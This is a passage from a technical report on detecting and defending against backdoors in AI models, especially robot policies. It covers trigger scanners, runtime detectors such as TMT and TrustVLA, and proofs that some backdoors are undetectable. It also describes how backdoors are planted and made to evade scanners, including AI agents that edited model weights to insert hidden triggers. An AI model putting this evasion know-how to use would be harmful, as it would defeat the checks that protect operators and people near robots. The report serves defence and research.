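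The method ranked the relevant topics better than chance for all eight backdoored models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, while random orderings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. The real trigger scored at least 7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't run that test.

These rankings somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers deliberately placed a few topics near the triggers and relied on one AI model to judge relevance. The method also helps less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no related topics point to it. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none was multimodal.

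Haselhorst and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoored model to stay close to the anchor. Without this extra training, the Voldemort backdoor worked every time and the Harry Potter topic ranked first of 518. In one test with it, the backdoor worked 48% of the time and the topic fell to 31st. Stronger settings weakened the backdoor further, and the researchers conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor behaviour.

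That conclusion is less reassuring when the model controls a robot. An arm that drops its load in half of triggered trials is still dangerous, and a reviewer who read only the top ten topics would have missed this backdoor.

### Searching for the cause of a known behaviour

Sometimes an operator knows which behaviour to worry about, such as a gripper opening too early, but not what might trigger it. To test this situation, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) created about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters in *ToxScreen*. They found that no method reliably revealed every backdoor.

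Three of the methods adjusted an input step by step to make the unwanted behaviour more likely. None recovered the planted trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to ignore its safety training without using the backdoor.

A simpler method tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time. It identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but Hughes and colleagues had added the trigger to the list of tokens. The method can therefore pick out an effective trigger, but only if the defender's list includes it.

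Triggers defined by meaning are harder to reconstruct than fixed strings. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe using a model's internal activity to search for such triggers, for example a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An object such as a red mug is more like these triggers than like a fixed string, because it can appear in many forms.

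The broadest evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. TrojAI started in 2020 and challenged research teams to separate clean models from backdoored ones. The models included image classifiers, language models, malware detectors and agents trained by reinforcement learning. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main approaches:

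| Approach | How it works | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model | Fast, and best on small models when the defender has reference models | The signs fade in large, complex models |
| Trigger inversion | Works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor | Arguably the most successful approach in the competition | Requires much more computing |

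A detector that worked on one kind of model often failed on another, and adapting it took the teams considerable work. This is a strong reason not to assume a scanner built for language models will work unchanged on robot policies.

The teams also found "natural" trojans, which models develop without an attacker by learning misleading shortcuts. An image classifier might associate cows with grass. A robot policy could learn to fail near red mugs if they appeared only in bad recordings. A scanner alarm therefore doesn't prove sabotage, although the operator would need to fix the policy either way.

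Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The failed searches in *ToxScreen* support part of that conclusion. Microsoft's results, published less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, suggest that the conclusion is too pessimistic about triggers that are fixed phrases the model has memorised.

### What could carry over to a robot policy

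The memory-leaking step is the hardest to transfer. SmolVLA outputs movements, so it could not produce an image of a trigger object, such as a red mug, even if it had memorised one. The developers also kept its language backbone frozen when they trained the base policy, so any text the backbone produced would reflect its earlier training, not the robot demonstrations. OpenVLA, which produces actions as tokens, might leak memorised action sequences, which could help reveal what a backdoor does but would not show the object that activates it.

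An operator could replace the first two steps with a list of possible triggers. Suppose a simulator can show the policy 1,000 objects in 20 places each, and the policy can process ten scenes a second. Testing all 20,000 scenes would take about 33 minutes. A six-joint arm with ten settings per joint has a million starting positions, and testing them all would take about 28 hours.

Both searches are feasible, but finding a backdoor that requires an object and an arm position together would mean testing 20 billion combinations, which would take about 63 years. Syeda and Elmahallawy's attack on SmolVLA requires three conditions at once. Testing only ten settings per joint could also miss a trigger that depends on a small change in position.

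The scoring step needs new baselines:

- Attention might point the other way. Microsoft's scanner looks for a prompt that draws little on the trigger. In one TrojAI experiment, though, trigger words received more attention in the poisoned model than in the clean one, and Bera, the image-repair system discussed earlier, looks for patches that receive unusually strong attention. The studies measured attention between different parts of the input and output, so they may not conflict, but a robot scanner could not assume either pattern.
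- Entropy is easy to calculate for OpenVLA, which assigns a probability to each action token. For SmolVLA, a tester could start from many different noise samples and measure how much the resulting movements vary. A clean policy may also have low entropy, however, because there is often only one sensible way to reach for a cup.
- Divergence from normal behaviour can have an innocent cause, such as an arm moving around a new object. The scanner would have to learn how much clean policies usually change when an object appears.

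The final step would suit DropVLA, whose trigger makes the gripper open. A tester could place a candidate trigger in many unrelated scenes and check whether the gripper opens in all of them. BadVLA has no fixed target movement, so the tester would need to simulate complete tasks and compare success rates.

Activation matching may be easier to adapt because it compares internal activations and needs no text output. An operator could fine-tune a clean base policy to imitate the suspect policy on ordinary camera frames, then look for scenes where the two policies' activations differ. If the trigger were a red mug, other mugs or red objects might also produce large differences and help the operator find it.

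If the suspect model inherited its backdoor from smolvla_base, using smolvla_base as the anchor could hide the backdoor, because both models might respond to the trigger in the same way. The operator would need an anchor from a separate line of development, which could be hard to find for a particular robot.

### Backdoors with no poisoned examples

An attacker can also create a backdoor without poisoned training data, so the scanner's first step has no poisoned data to extract. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 directly edit the weights of five vision-language models. The trigger was an image change too faint for a person to notice.

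On three models that screen images for harmful content, the trigger produced a "safe" verdict in 93 to 100% of cases. On two models that read text in images, it produced the attacker's chosen answer in 78 to 100% of cases. Performance on clean images barely changed. Each successful attack altered less than 0.03% of the weights and cost under $30. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one other attempt.

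The study did not include robot policies, but VLAs use vision-language models as backbones, so the same approach might work on them. If it did, it would remove much of the cost and expertise that the robot attacks described earlier required.

These edits can leave other evidence. Dabholkar and colleagues gave an AI agent read-only access to the weights, with no clean copy and no ability to run the model. The agent flagged every edited model and none of the clean ones. It found, for example, that a few layers had unusually large values while neighbouring layers looked normal.

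This result is promising, but the test included only seven edited models. A backdoor learned through training may be spread more evenly through the weights, and an attacker who expected an audit could try to make the edits less obvious.

Compressing the weights to 4 or 8 bits was not a reliable defence. Some backdoors survived, and in most other cases the edited model stopped working properly on clean images as well. The unedited models still worked after compression, so an unexpected breakdown could be a warning sign.

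When the original is public, the direct weight comparison described earlier is simpler. It would expose any edit to a backbone that the policy's publisher kept frozen, but not edits to weights the publisher retrained.

Some backdoors are hidden in the code that defines a model rather than in its weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* tests backdoors of this kind. With the trigger present, one of the models, Qwen3-VL, refused every question in two test sets, while its accuracy on clean inputs stayed the same.

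The paper also tested whether people could spot the hidden logic. Fourteen machine-learning practitioners had 15 minutes to compare clean and altered versions of the code for two models. None raised a security concern, and most preferred the altered version of each. The researchers then warned them that there might be a backdoor and gave them five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in one model, and nobody found the one in the other.

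Unlike the reviewers in that study, a robot operator often knows which version of the code is the original, because standard policies use code from a library such as LeRobot. Besides refusing custom Python, as recommended earlier, the operator can automatically compare any supplied code with the library's official release to find every changed line. Converted policies are harder to check because the exported file can contain its own computation graph. The operator can avoid relying on someone else's graph by converting the policy from checked source files.

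## TMT and TrustVLA: detecting a trigger while the robot runs

A backdoor that escapes every check before deployment does no harm until its trigger appears. The policy's response to the trigger may then leave signs in its internal activity, which runtime detectors look for while the robot works. *TMT*, the October 2026 paper whose retraining method this report described earlier, mainly presents a detector of the same name. TrustVLA, a detector from Fu and colleagues, also tries to remove the trigger from the camera image.

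TMT and TrustVLA both need white-box access, which means being able to inspect the policy's weights and internal activity as well as its outputs. Operators have this access if they run downloaded weights, but not if they send observations to a supplier's server and get back only actions.

### How TMT scores an observation

On each query, or request for new actions, the inputs enter the policy as tokens and pass through a stack of layers that each change them. TMT's token branch checks whether the tokens look ordinary on entry, and its layer branch checks whether they change in the usual way from one layer to the next. Either branch can raise an alarm. Both learn from rollouts without a trigger and leave the policy unchanged.

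The token branch uses the same kind of training as SmolVLA's action expert. The developers mix a set of tokens X with random noise ε, and a small network learns to predict ε − X. The network also receives the average of the tokens from the previous query as context. When the robot runs, the network receives X without noise. Since the noise averages zero, the ideal prediction is −X, and the score measures how far the network misses it:

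token score = average of (X + prediction)²

If one number in X is 2.0, a prediction of −1.9 contributes 0.01 to the average and a prediction of −1.4 contributes 0.36. The network was trained only on ordinary tokens, so its predictions should be less accurate on unusual ones. Computing each score takes about 3.4 milliseconds.

When the researchers plotted tokens from backdoored policies, the triggered queries had shifted away from the clean ones, but the two groups still overlapped. The layer branch therefore examines how the policy's layers change the tokens. A second network predicts the scaled change (H′ − H) ÷ σ, where H is the tokens before a layer, H′ is the tokens after it, and σ adjusts for some layers making larger changes than others.

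layer score = average of (predicted change − actual change)² over the K worst-predicted tokens

A small trigger object may affect only a few tokens, so an average over all of them could hide its effect.

### Setting the thresholds

TMT flags a rollout if any query in it raises an alarm, which makes false alarms add up. If each clean query had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a rollout of 60 queries would have a 45% chance of at least one. TMT therefore takes the highest score from each clean rollout and sets the token branch's threshold at

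99th percentile of these highest scores + their median absolute deviation

The second term is the typical distance of a score from the median, and it adds a safety margin.

TMT's layer branch estimates the probability that a clean rollout reaches a score as high as the current one. If 2 out of 200 clean rollouts did, the estimate is 1%. The branch raises an alarm when this estimate falls below a preset cutoff.

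An operator has to choose calibration rollouts carefully. The paper counts a rollout as benign if it contains no trigger, whether or not the robot completes its task. But an operator who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure it was absent. If the trigger were a red mug that stood on the table throughout calibration, TMT could learn to treat the mug's effects as normal.

### Tuning after a first incident

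The layer branch monitors only one pair of adjacent layers, which TMT chooses after a first incident. If the token branch flags a rollout on a familiar task as suspicious and the layer prediction errors are also abnormal, TMT treats the rollout as an incident, without anyone having to label it as malicious. TMT then selects the pair of layers whose error most exceeds its usual range, and the layer branch monitors that pair on every task, including new ones.

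The networks and thresholds therefore depend only on clean rollouts, but the choice of layers depends on a rollout in which the trigger has probably already worked once. The published results for unfamiliar tasks measure detection after that point. Before it, the operator has to rely on the token branch, which performs very differently on familiar and unfamiliar tasks:

| Attack | Token branch alone, familiar tasks | Token branch alone, unfamiliar tasks | Both branches, unfamiliar tasks |
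|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GoBA | 95.4% | 0.57% | 83.43% |
| DropVLA | 100% | 15.2% | 73.6% |

On unfamiliar tasks, the token branch flagged 0.57% of rollouts with GoBA's trigger and 1.14% of those without it, so it did not help detect the trigger. TMT would probably miss a backdoor like GoBA's if it first activated during an unfamiliar task.

### Results on unfamiliar tasks

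The main test used backdoored versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, on the ten long tasks of the LIBERO-10 suite. The researchers trained the detector on clean rollouts from three tasks and tested it on the others.

| Attack | Triggered rollouts detected | False-rejection rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 0 queries |
| GoBA | 83.43% | 8.57% | 0.28 queries |
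| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 queries |

The false-rejection rate is the share of untriggered rollouts in which the detector raises at least one alarm. The 8.57% rate for GoBA corresponds to 30 of 350 rollouts. The 0% rate for DropVLA appears to come from 250 rollouts. If so, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

GoBA is hard to detect because the robot moves normally while pursuing the wrong goal. For example, picking up a box is suspicious only if the robot was not instructed to do so.

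A delay of zero queries means TMT raises the alarm on the first query that includes the trigger, so the robot's software could discard the resulting actions before the arm moves. The average delay of 5.68 queries for DropVLA is much more serious. It would last nearly ten seconds on SmolVLA, where each query produces about 1.7 seconds of movement, but DropVLA opens the gripper within 0.05 seconds. The averages also exclude rollouts in which no alarm followed the trigger.

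### How TMT compares with other detectors

The researchers adapted ten other detectors, some built for backdoors in image or language models and some for robot failures. Two, TrustVLA and the anomaly detector ReDiffuser, matched TMT by catching every rollout with BadVLA's trigger, but the other eight each caught less than a quarter. None of the ten came close to TMT on the other two attacks, GoBA and DropVLA. The second-highest detection rate for GoBA was 42.86%, from a method that also flagged 42.86% of clean rollouts and so did no better than chance. The second-best detector for DropVLA was FIPER, a failure detector, which caught 26% of triggered rollouts with no false alarms.

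Part of the problem was the thresholds. STRIP, a backdoor detector from 2019, scored a triggered GoBA rollout higher than a clean one in 94% of comparisons, yet it detected only 4% of triggered rollouts. Its threshold suited the familiar tasks but was too high for the new ones.

When the researchers trained the detectors on clean rollouts from every task, STRIP caught 80.4% of GoBA's triggered rollouts and FIPER caught all of DropVLA's. TMT's false-rejection rate for GoBA fell from 8.57% to 0.6%, and its detection rate rose to 95.4%. A packing arm with a fixed set of tasks could probably get results closer to these if the operator records clean rollouts of each task and recalibrates when the work changes.

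TMT's lead was also smaller on other models. With GoBA in π0.5, TMT detected 87.67% of triggered rollouts and FIPER detected 86.67%, although TMT had no false alarms and FIPER flagged 8% of clean rollouts. The paper calls its comparisons post-hoc, and its researchers adapted all the competing methods themselves, so those methods may not have performed as well as they could.

The team also tested GoBA on a real WidowX arm running π0.5. In one demonstration, the robot had to put a carrot in a pot, but with an eggplant in view it picked up a knife instead and moved it toward the middle of the workspace. The team trained TMT on two pick-and-place tasks and tested it on two others, with 30 rollouts per task. It flagged every triggered rollout and no clean ones.

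RND, a general anomaly detector from 2018, did equally well on the real arm, although it had caught under 1% of GoBA's triggered rollouts in simulation. This suggests the physical test was fairly easy. Even with no false alarms in 60 clean rollouts, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 5%.

### TrustVLA's search for a visual trigger

Fu and colleagues look for an unusual pattern in the policy's uncertainty. At any layer, the language model inside a VLA can convert a token's internal state into a score for every entry in its vocabulary. TrustVLA turns these scores into positive amounts of evidence, adds them to get a total E, and calculates

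uncertainty = V ÷ (E + 2V)

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Uncertainty is 0.5 when there is no evidence and approaches zero as evidence grows.

In a clean scene, uncertainty varies from one part of the image to another. In the backdoored models that TrustVLA studied, a trigger made it nearly uniform in the later layers. TrustVLA's risk score combines three signs: unusually low uncertainty, unusually strong evidence, and unusual variation between image patches in the first layer. The threshold comes from clean rollouts, much as in TMT.

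When the score is too high, TrustVLA looks for patches that receive more attention in the deeper layers than in the model as a whole. It hides small groups of these patches, up to about 6% of the image, and recalculates the score each time. If hiding a group brings the score back to normal, TrustVLA redraws that area, much like the Bera image-repair system described earlier. If that never happens, it signals that the robot should stop.

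On four LIBERO suites, TrustVLA flagged 1,989 of 2,000 rollouts with BadVLA's trigger and all 2,000 with INFUSE's. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean rollouts of each policy. After the repairs, the average attack success rate was 7.0% for BadVLA and 2.2% for INFUSE.

Recovery was less complete on a real arm running π0.5, where a purple block was BadVLA's trigger:

| Task | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, with TrustVLA |
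|---|---|---|---|
| Put strawberries in a bowl | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Place and stack blocks | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

Monitoring added 6 to 21 milliseconds to a clean query, on top of roughly 100 milliseconds for the policy itself. The published averages imply that searching for the trigger takes longer, about 0.4 seconds per search, and the robot needs something safe to do during that time.

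TrustVLA is designed for triggers in a small, removable part of the image. Like Bera, it can't remove a trigger that is a word or an arm position. It also can't remove one that is a filter over the whole image or an object the task requires. Li and colleagues, who built Bera, note that triggers combining several kinds of input often evade defences that examine only one kind.

Even a visible object can defeat TrustVLA. In *TMT*'s tests on unfamiliar tasks, TrustVLA again caught every BadVLA rollout, but it flagged only 18% of rollouts with GoBA's toxic box and 51% of those without it. Training on every task barely helped. Fu and colleagues developed TrustVLA on two attacks that make the robot fail, whereas GoBA makes it carry out a different task competently, so the internal signs may differ. *TMT*'s adaptation of TrustVLA may also have been imperfect. Syeda and Elmahallawy found that some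 newer backdoors evade several detectors, although other detectors still flag them.

### Why almost every alarm could be false

A false-rejection rate of 8.57% may sound tolerable, but triggers are likely to be rare. Suppose that one rollout in 100,000 contains GoBA's trigger and that TMT performs as it did on unfamiliar tasks. In ten million rollouts:

- 100 contain the trigger, and TMT flags about 83 of them.
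- 9,999,900 do not, and TMT flags about 857,000 of them.

Only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. In general, if p is the share of rollouts with a trigger, d the detection rate and f the false-rejection rate, then

share of alarms that are real = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

An arm that completes one rollout a minute, day and night, would produce about 123 false alarms a day and encounter the trigger about once every 69 days. Better detection would hardly help. If TMT caught every triggered rollout, one alarm in about 8,600 would be real. Reducing false alarms has a much larger effect:

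| Case | Detection rate | False-rejection rate | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoBA, unfamiliar tasks | 83.43% | 8.57% | 1 in 10,300 |
| GoBA, familiar tasks | 95.4% | 0.6% | 1 in 630 |
| BadVLA, unfamiliar tasks | 100% | 0.57% | 1 in 570 |
| Hypothetical target | 83.43% | 0.00083% | 1 in 2 |

No published test is large enough to show that a detector meets the target in the last row. To be 95% confident that it does, an operator would need about 360,000 clean rollouts without an alarm. Running that many would take the same arm 250 days. TrustVLA raised no false alarms in 2,000 rollouts, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.15%. At that rate, only one alarm in 150 would be real.

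Security researchers call this problem the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 records would mean only about 2% of alarms were real. Axelsson expected the person in charge to learn to ignore every alarm. An attacker could exploit this by leaving odd but harmless objects near a robot until its operators switched the detector off.

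The figure of one in 100,000 is only an illustration. If the policy has no backdoor, every alarm is false. If it has one and someone leaves the trigger on the table, the next hundred rollouts may all contain the trigger. Repeated alarms are therefore more informative than single ones. With the GoBA figures, an alarm is about 9.7 times as likely in a triggered rollout as in a clean one, so five independent alarms in a row would raise the odds from one in 100,000 to nearly even. But the alarms would not be independent, because an unfamiliar task could cause a series of false ones.

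### What the robot should do on an alarm

If the arm stopped for every alarm and a worker spent two minutes on each, 123 false alarms would take up about four hours a day. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative. A robot could also respond in stages:

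1. Discard the new actions, hold the arm still and keep the gripper closed.
2. Take new images and calculate the scores again.
3. If the alarm continues, back away along the path the arm has just taken, using a simple program instead of the policy.
4. Wait for a person to inspect the scene before restarting the policy.

The second stage would clear alarms caused by a passing shadow, but probably not those caused by an unfamiliar task. It would also correctly keep an alarm caused by a real trigger that stayed in view.

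The operator has to choose a safe state for each stage of a task in advance, because holding still is not always the safest response. An arm that has trapped someone's hand needs to release it, and one holding a pan over a flame needs to move away.

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, survey systems that halt the robot, return it to an earlier state or make a new plan. Some use a vision-language model to diagnose the failure, but these run only about once a second, too slowly to prevent a fast collision. A lighter monitor called RC-NF can give a warning in under 100 milliseconds. Many of these systems address ordinary failures, in which the policy is trustworthy. If a backdoor caused the alarm, rerunning the same policy with the trigger still in view could produce the same behaviour.

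The software should also save the images, instruction, joint positions and policy hash from each alarm. Staff could then recreate the scene with the arm fenced off and remove one object at a time. If the robot behaves normally only when the red mug is gone, the mug is a likely trigger, which staff need to know for the retraining method described earlier.

### Limits that do not depend on the policy

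Limits on speed and force can reduce harm even if every detector misses the trigger. An intruder who took over the policy server, for example through the LeRobot flaw, could disable TMT or TrustVLA, since both read the policy's internal activity. A separate safety controller should enforce the limits so that the intruder cannot disable them too.

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. According to IBF Solutions, its second part now includes the rules for robots that share space with people. Such a robot can be made safer by monitoring its distance to people and adjusting its speed, or by limiting its power and force. A robot with limited power and force usually works without a fence and can still touch someone. ANSI, the US standards body, reports that the 2025 edition of the first part adds cybersecurity requirements where they affect robot safety.

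A speed limit reduces the energy of a collision and the distance the arm travels before it stops. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so slowing an arm from 1 metre per second to 0.25 cuts its energy by a factor of 16. During a 0.4-second delay, the slower arm moves 10 centimetres instead of 40.

| Backdoored behaviour | What speed and force limits can do | What they cannot prevent |
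|---|---|---|
| Arm swings toward a person | Slow or stop it, and soften any contact | Every contact, if the robot works without a fence |
| Arm drifts away from its task | Make the movement gentler | The failed task |
| Gripper drops its load | Very little | Injury or a spill below |
| Robot moves the wrong object | Make the movement gentler | The object ending up in a dangerous place |
| Robot picks up a knife | Reduce the force behind it | A cut |

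A dropped load is a problem however slowly the arm moves, because an object that falls one metre lands at about 4.4 metres per second. A force limit also protects much less when the robot holds something sharp. A force of 50 newtons over 5 square centimetres produces a pressure of 0.1 megapascals, but the same force on a 1-square-millimetre point produces 50 megapascals.

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, warns in its technical manual that robots able to lift only 3 kilograms can look harmless and still "be used in very dangerous applications". Safety testing therefore has to cover the tool and the load as well as the arm.

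Some systems filter the policy's movements more precisely, replacing each proposed action u with the permitted action a that minimises ‖a − u‖² before it reaches the motors. This can keep the arm out of a forbidden area. Li and colleagues note in their survey that such filters prevent collisions but do not take the task into account, and that overly strict ones block valid actions and lower the success rate. A filter that checked only for collisions would allow the arm to move a toxic box slowly through free space.

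Operators can add simple rules for these remaining cases. A separate controller could keep the gripper closed unless the arm is over an approved area, with an emergency release in case it traps someone. This could block many of DropVLA's drops even if the operator doesn't know the trigger. GoBA can make the robot misuse only objects within its reach, so keeping knives and hazardous containers elsewhere prevents some of the most dangerous misuse.

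## Undetectable backdoors: what the theory rules out

Every check described so far can miss a backdoor. Better tools may close some of the gaps, but researchers have proved that others will remain however good the tools become. Each proof applies only to particular models and attackers, and few apply to anything like a robot policy.

### What a run of clean tests can show

Suppose an operator runs a policy n times and never sees a certain dangerous behaviour, such as the arm swinging toward a person. If the behaviour has probability p in each rollout and the rollouts are independent, the chance of n clean rollouts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The operator can reject, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is therefore where

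(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean rollouts, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. An arm that completes one rollout a minute could still misbehave about four times a day at that rate.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If the trigger is present in a share q of the test rollouts, then

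p = q × (failure rate with the trigger) + (1 − q) × (failure rate without it)

Suppose a red mug appears in one rollout in 100,000 and the policy always fails when it does. Then p is 0.001%, well below the 0.3% limit, and there is a 99% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 rollouts. The operator's conclusion about p would be correct, but an attacker who puts a red mug on the table raises q to 1, and the policy fails every time.

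Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, trained two agents to get through a field of lava in a simple simulated world. One agent was clean, and the other walked into the lava whenever the lava squares formed a cross. In 1,000 episodes without the cross, both agents succeeded about 95% of the time.

### Defenders who can query and defenders who can look inside

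Besides running random tests, a defender can study the weights or choose inputs likely to expose a trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether any such method could always work.

In the theory, a dishonest trainer returns a classifier (a model that assigns a label to each input) and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives whatever label the trainer wants. The defender receives either this classifier or an honestly trained one and must determine which it is. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means roughly that the running time stays manageable as the model grows.

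The definition has a weaker version, which applies to a defender who can only send inputs and see the outputs (query access), and a stronger version, which applies to a defender who can also inspect the weights (white-box access).

### A signature check inside the model

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can backdoor any classifier in a way that a defender with query access cannot detect. The proof uses digital signatures, which publishers also use to sign model files. The backdoored model checks whether part of each input is a valid signature. If it is, the model outputs the attacker's chosen label. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original.

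Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can feasibly find even one input on which the two models differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key make new ones. These guarantees rest on the standard assumption that nobody can forge the signatures.

The construction doesn't hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. An inspector might therefore discover the backdoor but still be unable to activate it.

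Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a trainer can rewrite any neural network so that it computes the same function but further training by gradient descent, the standard method, never changes it. An operator who tried to fine-tune such a network would probably notice, because it could not learn the new task. But most natural versions of the signature backdoor also survive gradient descent. This is a theoretical reason, in addition to the INFUSE experiments, not to rely on clean fine-tuning.

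### Backdoors that survive inspection of the weights

The 2022 white-box result covers a much narrower class of models, networks with one hidden layer of random features. The training program draws that layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. A dishonest trainer can draw the hidden layer's weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. In one version, telling the two distributions apart would require solving mathematical problems that underlie modern encryption.

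The trainer can run the agreed program on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A training record that covers just the code and data would not reveal the attack. The proof-of-training-data protocol described earlier should make the attack much harder, because it derives the random numbers from a hash of the dataset.

This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version. The attacker activates it by adding the same secret pattern to any input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can copy the pattern.

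*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided the publisher obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its designs or private training data.

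The proof by Kalavasis and colleagues uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of obfuscation that makes it infeasible to tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size someone started with. The method turns the network into a logic circuit, obfuscates the circuit and turns it back into a network. If honest publishers also release models in this form, an inspector can't tell which ones contain a backdoor. The researchers describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and an obfuscated network would look nothing like a standard SmolVLA checkpoint.

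### Newer results for deep networks

In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a result for deep networks that does not require obfuscation. Their networks must meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- In the remaining layers, small changes can't become very large ones, or the reverse.
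- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values.

Even a defender with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing whether a model has a backdoor. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the defender's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Compressing a million numbers to 100 would limit the advantage to about 1%.

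The backdoor also works differently. The attacker can add a secret pattern to any input and barely change the output. This could hide a change in the input from the model, but it does not let the attacker choose an action.

Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using the same secret to prove who trained a model. The trainer would reveal the pattern, and anyone could check it with two queries. This would establish provenance without a signature file, but only for models that meet the three conditions.

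They also criticise the 2022 paper for not establishing how much power its white-box backdoors give the attacker. In the version based on encryption problems, someone without the key can create misleading inputs more effectively than the person who planted the backdoor.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) argues that white-box undetectability is also possible for ordinary pretrained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) objects that this proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the clean model with noise added to its weights, instead of with the clean model itself. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a test that detects the noise. Eggen and colleagues present their own backdoor for image classifiers but only conjecture that it is undetectable.

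These theorems show only that some backdoors can escape detection. Scanners such as Microsoft's can still catch backdoors planted by simpler methods.

### Flagging a trigger when it arrives

A runtime detector has an advantage over a scanner because it sees the triggered input. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied when this is enough to detect a backdoor. In their game, the attacker chooses a function, receives a random trigger and changes the function's output on that trigger and very few other inputs. The defender then receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with its trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

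The defender can collect the function's answers on ordinary inputs, learn to predict its behaviour from them, and compare the predicted answer for the suspicious input with the function's actual answer. A mismatch suggests a trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

This works efficiently when the function belongs to a class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But Christiano and colleagues also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient detector works for every logic circuit of manageable size. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so no runtime detector, including TMT and TrustVLA, can both run efficiently and guarantee that it will catch every backdoor in every network.

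That negative result assumes an attacker who can choose the altered function directly. Someone who only contributes training data has less control.

### Why poisoned labels cannot hide a rule

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that an attacker who only poisons labels can't get the kind of protection that digital signatures provide. The theorem concerns the trigger rule, which determines whether an input activates the backdoor. A rule such as "the instruction contains this word" is simple, but a rule based on a secret key could accept endless triggers that only the attacker can produce.

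The argument has four steps:

1. The attacker labels a set of examples as triggered or not and trains a model on them. Apart from these labels, nothing in the training depends on the rule.
2. If the attack works, the model misbehaves on new triggered inputs and behaves normally on others.
3. Anyone can therefore use the model to predict whether a new input satisfies the rule, by checking whether it misbehaves. The training procedure has turned labelled examples into a predictor of the rule, so it has learned the rule.
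4. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and get an equally good predictor.

If the attacker's model misses 5% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other inputs, the defender can expect the same error rates. By the same argument, if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, no efficient training procedure can install it through labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker had 10,000 trigger examples. One of the two rules depended on the number in a single secret position, and the other combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers.

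| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86 to 94% | 85 to 93% |
| Secret combination of all 16 | 50 to 51% | 48 to 51% |

Guessing would score 50%. With the harder rule, the attacker's models still classified 82 to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many individual triggers without learning the rule.

### The examples a defender may not have

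The theorem assumes the defender already has labelled trigger examples, but an operator who has just downloaded a policy has none. Kaneko suggests the examples could come from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations after an incident.

One experiment tested whether a defender could get examples from the backdoored model itself. The trigger was a set of one to ten text strings that all had to be present. An existing search method proposed likely triggers, and the defender labelled them using the model's responses. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, it generally needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed even when the defender used 10,000 examples. The search was also given the response the attacker wanted, which a robot operator may not know.

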